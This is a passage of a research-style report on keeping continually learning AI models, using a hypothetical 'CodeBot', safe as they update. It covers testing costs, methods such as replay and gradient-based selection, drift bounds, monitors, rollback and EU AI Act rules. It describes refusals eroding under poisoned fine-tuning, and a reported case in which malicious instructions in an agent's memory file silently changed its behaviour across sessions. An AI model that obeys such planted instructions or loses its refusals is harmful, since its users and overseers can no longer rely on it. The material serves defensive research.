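The cost of this testing depends on how many models there are and how often they change, as Chan says. For a single model on Cursor's five-hour cycle, 765 prompts per checkpoint comes to about 3,700 a day, which is cheap if a program scores the answers. Chan also imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. This one test would then require about 550 million prompts a day. Testing by human experts would become impractical at a much smaller scale.

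Frequent testing causes statistical problems too. With a 5% false alarm rate and a new checkpoint every five hours, the developer would get a false alarm about every four days, and half of these would be apparent improvements. Each test also has a 20% chance of missing a real fall to 97%. If the developer responds to each failed test by training another checkpoint, and all of them have the same fault, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the first five will pass.

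These figures hold only if the prompts cover the situations in which the behaviour changed. A thousand ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the problem in the model that gave misaligned answers only to people on fishing trips.

### Which checkpoint to compare with

A developer might block any update that lowers the refusal rate by more than one percentage point. If each update is compared only with the previous checkpoint, ten updates could each pass and together lower the rate from 99% to 89%. This would take about two days if the model updated every five hours. Comparing each update with the checkpoint that evaluators originally tested would block the second of these updates.

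Comparing a checkpoint with the original model also takes fewer prompts than comparing it with the previous checkpoint, because the accumulated change may be larger. Detecting a drop from 99% to 98% between neighbouring checkpoints takes about 2,300 prompts per checkpoint, while detecting an accumulated drop from 99% to 89% takes about 85.

The original model can become a poor standard, though, because some of what it did may no longer be right. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that two related inputs get consistent answers without specifying what the answer should be. For example, traffic law might change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey the current law equally by day and by night. Similarly, CodeBot could be required to treat a malware request the same way in French and English. This would catch some inconsistencies, but CodeBot would still pass if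 it wrote malware in both languages.

### Replaying refusals

A developer can try to prevent drift as well as detect it. *Unforgotten Safety*, by Alssum and colleagues, tests several standard methods for reducing forgetting. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks. In some runs the fine-tuning data was all harmless, and in others 10% of the examples were harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

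The most reliable method was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before the new training, the developer stores some harmful requests along with the safe model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits for a stored request $x$, and $z$ is the safe model's. The model is therefore under pressure to reproduce the safe checkpoint's scores for each token, as well as the refusal itself. If a developer kept the original scores through every later update, they would act as a fixed anchor. Recording new ones from each successor would let the anchor drift.

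Another method, A-GEM, uses stored examples to correct the direction of each update. When the gradient for the new task, $g$, points against the gradient for safety, $g_s$, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g' = g - \frac{g\cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s$$

For instance, if $g$ is (3, −1) and $g_s$ is (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). To a first approximation, the step then doesn't change the loss on the stored refusals. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety, and needs no stored examples during the new training.

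The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after training on maths, film reviews and code, in that order.

| Method | Harmless data | 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 6.2 / 46.4 | 76.7 / 78.3 / 86.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.5 | 2.3 / 5.9 / 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 1.6 / 0.4 | 16.6 / 15.0 / 6.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 1.6 / 8.7 | not given |
| Refusals mixed into the data (SafeInstr) | not given | 5.8 / 6.4 / 7.2 |

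These are large improvements. Mixing in refusals alone achieved most of the benefit on the poisoned data, so the stored scores help but aren't essential. DER also needed few examples. With 50 stored examples for 5,000 maths problems, 3.5% of harmful requests succeeded under poisoning, compared with 2.3% with 250. This is some evidence that a 1% share of good examples can be enough, at least over one short round of training.

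A fourth method, Learning without Forgetting, also seems to do well, but harmful requests succeed at identical rates on clean and poisoned data in all three tasks, which may be a copying error. When harmful examples rose to 20% of the maths data, its rate reached 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER.

DER made the model refuse more harmless requests, which would irritate customers. After poisoned maths training, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the ordinary fine-tuned model refused 1.3%. The DER model also solved slightly fewer maths problems. A developer who tracked only malware refusals would consider DER a great success and overlook the people who can't get help with legitimate security work.

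The experiment somewhat favours replay, because the researchers had given the starting model a single, fairly small round of safety training and then replayed examples from the same source. A commercial model has had much more varied training, and its developer would have to decide which behaviours to store examples of.

### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

Bach and colleagues take another approach, which needs no store of safe answers. They had found that examples with large gradients weaken refusals most, so their method leaves them out:

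1. For a batch of training examples, compute the current model's loss on each one.
2. Discard examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%.
3. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
4. Train on those closest to the median, keeping a number equal to 20% of the batch.

They tested it on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the checkpoints after each task.

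| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Middling gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Random selection is the fairest comparison because training on fewer examples causes less damage on its own. Compared with random selection, choosing examples by gradient cut the attack success rate by between two fifths and two thirds. On a second set of attacks, Llama's rate was 27.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.0% after fine-tuning on examples chosen by gradient.

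The method slows the loss of refusals but doesn't stop it. Only 2 to 3% of harmful requests succeeded with Qwen 2.5 and Llama before any of this training, so an average of 10.2% or 18.3% afterwards is a substantial increase. Success rates also varied a lot between stages, and users would have been exposed to the worst checkpoint as well as the average one.

Bach and colleagues' main results show a small improvement in Llama's safety with EWC, from 44.2% to 40.2%, although they say that EWC notably worsened it. EWC did worse on the second set of attacks. Their conclusion that EWC is unreliable is fair, since it helped Qwen 2.5 a great deal and Llama hardly at all.

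Choosing examples with the *smallest* gradients protected refusals even better, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. That trade-off could be worse in live learning. When a user corrects a mistake that CodeBot made confidently, the correction is likely to have a large gradient, because it differs so much from what CodeBot would have written. Filtering it out protects the old behaviour partly by preventing CodeBot from learning from the correction. The method also adds about 51% to the computation needed for training.

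### Repeating character training

Replaying refusals protects only a narrow kind of good behaviour. A developer could instead repeat some of the model's character training between periods of use. However, Byrnes expects this to lose its effect as the model moves away from human text, and general safety data made little difference to how Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot behaved.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, come closer to a long programme of this sort, with six sets of preferences that a model learns one after another. Their loss is a modified form of direct preference optimisation:

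$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\sigma(r))^2\,\ln\sigma(r)$$

Here $r$ measures how much more strongly the model favours the better answer over the worse one than a reference model does. A new pair with $\sigma(r)$ at 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, and a pair the model has learned well, with $\sigma(r)$ at 0.9, gets 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on new or forgotten preferences.

After each task, LifeAlign puts 20% of the examples into a store for replay. It then compares the new weight update with earlier ones, and shrinks the part that lies in the same directions:

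$$\Delta' = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{shared}}, \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

The researchers report that LifeAlign keeps earlier preferences better than existing methods, but two features could cause problems over a longer run. When the store is full, the method discards its oldest examples first, so if there is room for five tasks, adding a sixth removes the first, which for a deployed model might be honesty. The shrinking step also treats everything in $\Delta_{\text{shared}}$ as a conflict, when some of it may reinforce earlier training. If a developer repeated the same character training every week, LifeAlign could weaken those updates.

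### Limits on divergence

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and to be evaluated again if it moved further. KL divergence is an obvious candidate for measuring this distance, but a small divergence can still allow a large change in rare behaviour.

Suppose the tested CodeBot complies with a malware request with probability $q$. If its whole answer to that request may diverge by at most $D$ nats, the new probability $p$ has to satisfy

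$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le D$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, a limit of 0.01 nats allows compliance to rise to 0.8%, a limit of 0.1 nats to 3.7%, and a limit of 1 nat to 22%. These are worst cases, and the divergence in an actual update might come from harmless changes, such as wording. But a developer who wants a guarantee has to set a very tight limit and measure divergence on malware requests rather than on everyday coding. Divergence also has to be measured from the original checkpoint, because resetting the reference lets small divergences build up.

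In Bach and colleagues' sequence of tasks, a KL penalty relative to the aligned model barely helped. A hard limit might still help, because a penalty, unlike a limit, allows large drift when the task gains are big enough. But the result suggests that an ordinary penalty isn't a substitute for a hard limit.

Bach and colleagues also draw on work describing a "safety basin", a region of weight settings within which a model keeps refusing. Outside it, refusals collapse abruptly. If that picture is right, a developer can't safely assume that damage grows in proportion to how far the weights have moved, and several months without trouble might only mean that the model hasn't reached the edge of the basin.

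Researchers have also suggested limiting how far the updated model can diverge from the tested one as it generates an answer. The developer would keep the tested checkpoint available and let it take over the answer once the updated model passed that limit. CodeBot could then diverge on the few tokens where its experience mattered, such as the name of a company's own library, and leave the rest to the tested checkpoint. This would be easier to enforce than a promise about future weights, but changing a single token can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

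### Separating what may change from what may not

The Initiative also proposes putting safety behaviour in a stable part of the system and learning in a changeable part. Current networks have no such division, because any weight can contribute to both. Freezing some weights wouldn't be enough, since changes to the rest could override their effect.

O-LoRA partially implements this separation. It gives each new task an adapter that changes the weights in directions orthogonal to those of earlier tasks, so that learning a new task interferes less with earlier ones. In Bach and colleagues' results, it was the second-best method for Qwen 2.5, but average task performance fell to 55.7%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the other two models, it preserved safety fairly well and improved task performance.

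Chan borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web. Experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, while those near the centre, such as the rules of logic, rarely change. She asks, as a research question, whether networks could have a similar core that continual learning leaves unchanged, and how anyone would make sure it contains the right values. She also notes some evidence that fine-tuning often adds a shallow layer on top of existing abilities.

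A separate program that checks CodeBot's answers is more practical to keep fixed. Chan says such classifiers might still work, including probes, which detect signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity with a fraction of the usual computation. A classifier that reads only the finished text doesn't change when CodeBot does. A probe is more vulnerable because an update could change the internal activity it was trained to interpret. Chan cautions that neither is sufficient alone, even for today's models.

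The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could eventually provide a faster check. If researchers knew which 50 features produce refusals, they could check those after every update instead of sampling thousands of prompts, and perhaps find damage before it affected behaviour. But the features could remain intact while CodeBot learned not to use them for customers who complain. The Initiative acknowledges that the tools for tracking such mechanisms as a model learns don't exist yet.

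### Logs and rollback

If prevention fails, the developer needs to be able to restore an earlier version of the model. Saving every checkpoint is affordable for one shared model. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a checkpoint every five hours for six months would take about 12 terabytes. For personal assistants, the developer could store each user's small adapter instead of another full copy of the model.

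The Initiative also wants detailed logs of what a model learned from deployment, so that investigators can reconstruct how its behaviour changed. With saved checkpoints, they could find a sudden change quickly by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Nine tests would be enough for 500 checkpoints. This wouldn't work for refusals that weakened a little with every update, because no single update would be responsible.

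Logs have to cover an agent's stored text as well as its weights. According to *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026), Cisco researchers showed in March 2026 that malicious instructions in Claude Code's memory file could silently change its behaviour across sessions and projects. The agent treated the file as authoritative, so restoring old weights would not have fixed the problem.

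Rollback also discards everything useful that the model learned after the fault arose, which could be months of learning if the fault took a long time to detect. The developer would have to fix the reward before restarting training, or CodeBot might learn the same habit again. Restoring the weights also doesn't remove malware that CodeBot has already written.

### Testing histories instead of checkpoints

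Even a perfect test of today's CodeBot wouldn't show what next month's users will teach it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose studying the paths that a system's behaviour can take. They write the system's response to an input $x$ as a draw from

$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\,x)$$

where $z_{s,t}$ is everything the system carries with it at turn $t$ of session $s$, including its weights, its stored notes and the conversation so far. In a frozen system $z$ never changes. In a learning one, two copies that began the same can answer the same question differently, because their users gave them different experiences.

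Developers would first put the system in a sandbox, a controlled environment where it has long histories of interaction with simulated users, some acting as ordinary customers and others trying to corrupt it. At intervals, evaluators would pause the learning and measure what the system can do and tends to do. The developers would then train a separate monitor on these histories to forecast how a deployed copy will change. If a copy of CodeBot looked likely to start writing malware next week, the developer could stop its learning now.

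*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends a similar change even for models with fixed weights, since memory settings and instructions can alter a model's behaviour over many sessions. Evaluators could vary the order in which a simulated user reveals personal facts, or the time between sessions, and check whether the system corrects a harmful pattern or continues it. The paper warns that a simulated user's distress or dependence isn't evidence that real people would respond the same way.

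Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles. One is that learning might be chaotic, as weather is, so that tiny differences grow until prediction fails. If the difference between two copies of a model grows by 10% with each update, an initial difference of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 73 updates. Measuring the starting point a hundred times more precisely would delay this by only about 48 updates, or ten days if the model updates every five hours.

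The system might also have several patterns of behaviour that tend to persist once it enters them, and a sandbox could miss some of these. If 300 simulated histories all ended well, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar histories end badly. Among a million separately learning copies, up to about 10,000 could still go bad, and real users may do things the simulated users never did.

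The paper suggests that developers choose designs that are easier to predict. A contractive update rule would make differences between copies shrink over time. Gated adaptation would prevent a system from learning beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable, and a circuit-breaker would pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track it. These are sensible aims, but a contractive rule could also erase differences that customers want, such as knowledge of their own code. The paper presents an agenda, and the monitors it calls for would first have to be shown to work on current systems.

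### Safeguards over long runs

The experiments stop far short of the 130 or so updates in six months of daily learning.

| Safeguard | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|
| DER and similar replay | One round of fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 task examples |
| Selection by gradient; O-LoRA | Four tasks in sequence |
| LifeAlign | Six sets of preferences in sequence |
| KL penalty in reward training | NVIDIA's eight-stage run, with a moving reference |
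| Tests before each release | Live use at Cursor, whose published results concern coding |
| Rollback | Single cases, such as OpenAI's return to an older GPT-4o |
| Hard drift bounds; predictive monitors | Proposals |

A short experiment can make a failing safeguard look sound. Suppose a method lets each update lower the log-odds of refusing by 0.02. After four updates, the refusal rate has fallen from 99% to 98.9%, a change too small for any practical test to detect. After 130 updates, it is 88%. A university group could easily afford an experiment of that length on a small model. It would need to use varied tasks, including some that reward bad conduct, and compare every checkpoint with the first.

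### What EU law requires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that current rules, including the European Union's AI Act, assume a clear line between developing a system and deploying it. That is broadly fair, though the Act has provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit decisions, and AI in certain regulated products. A general coding assistant like CodeBot would usually not count as high-risk.

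Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might favour graduates of one university, lead a company to hire more of them, and then learn from the company's records that such graduates are the ones who get hired.

Article 43 covers the conformity assessment, in which a provider establishes that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to a summary by the compliance publisher The Art of Service, changes to a learning system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

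This exception could work well with drift bounds. A provider could document how the hiring tool learns, what accuracy and bias requirements it must meet, and when learning stops. The exception is harder to apply to open-ended learning, because a provider can specify the update procedure in advance without knowing what the system will learn. If "pre-determined" covered any result of a documented procedure, the exception would allow almost unlimited drift.

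The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, recently changed these dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Obligations for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products under existing safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter. They therefore cover Article 15, which is in Section 2, but not Article 43, which is in Section 5. In practice, though, an Article 43 assessment has little to check until the requirements themselves apply.

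Providers of high-risk systems will also have to keep monitoring them after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Omnibus dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template, but the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The guidance could specify which checkpoint a provider should compare the current model with, which would matter more for a system that keeps learning than for a frozen one.

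Even good monitoring wouldn't settle who is responsible for a change. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a developer that carefully prevents its model from discriminating by race. A second company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate while using it. The agent probably couldn't have detected the change, and the developer, which has the expertise to detect it, may no longer control or even see the copy that changed. Giving the developer continuous access to every copy would help, but it would also let the developer watch the agent's clients.
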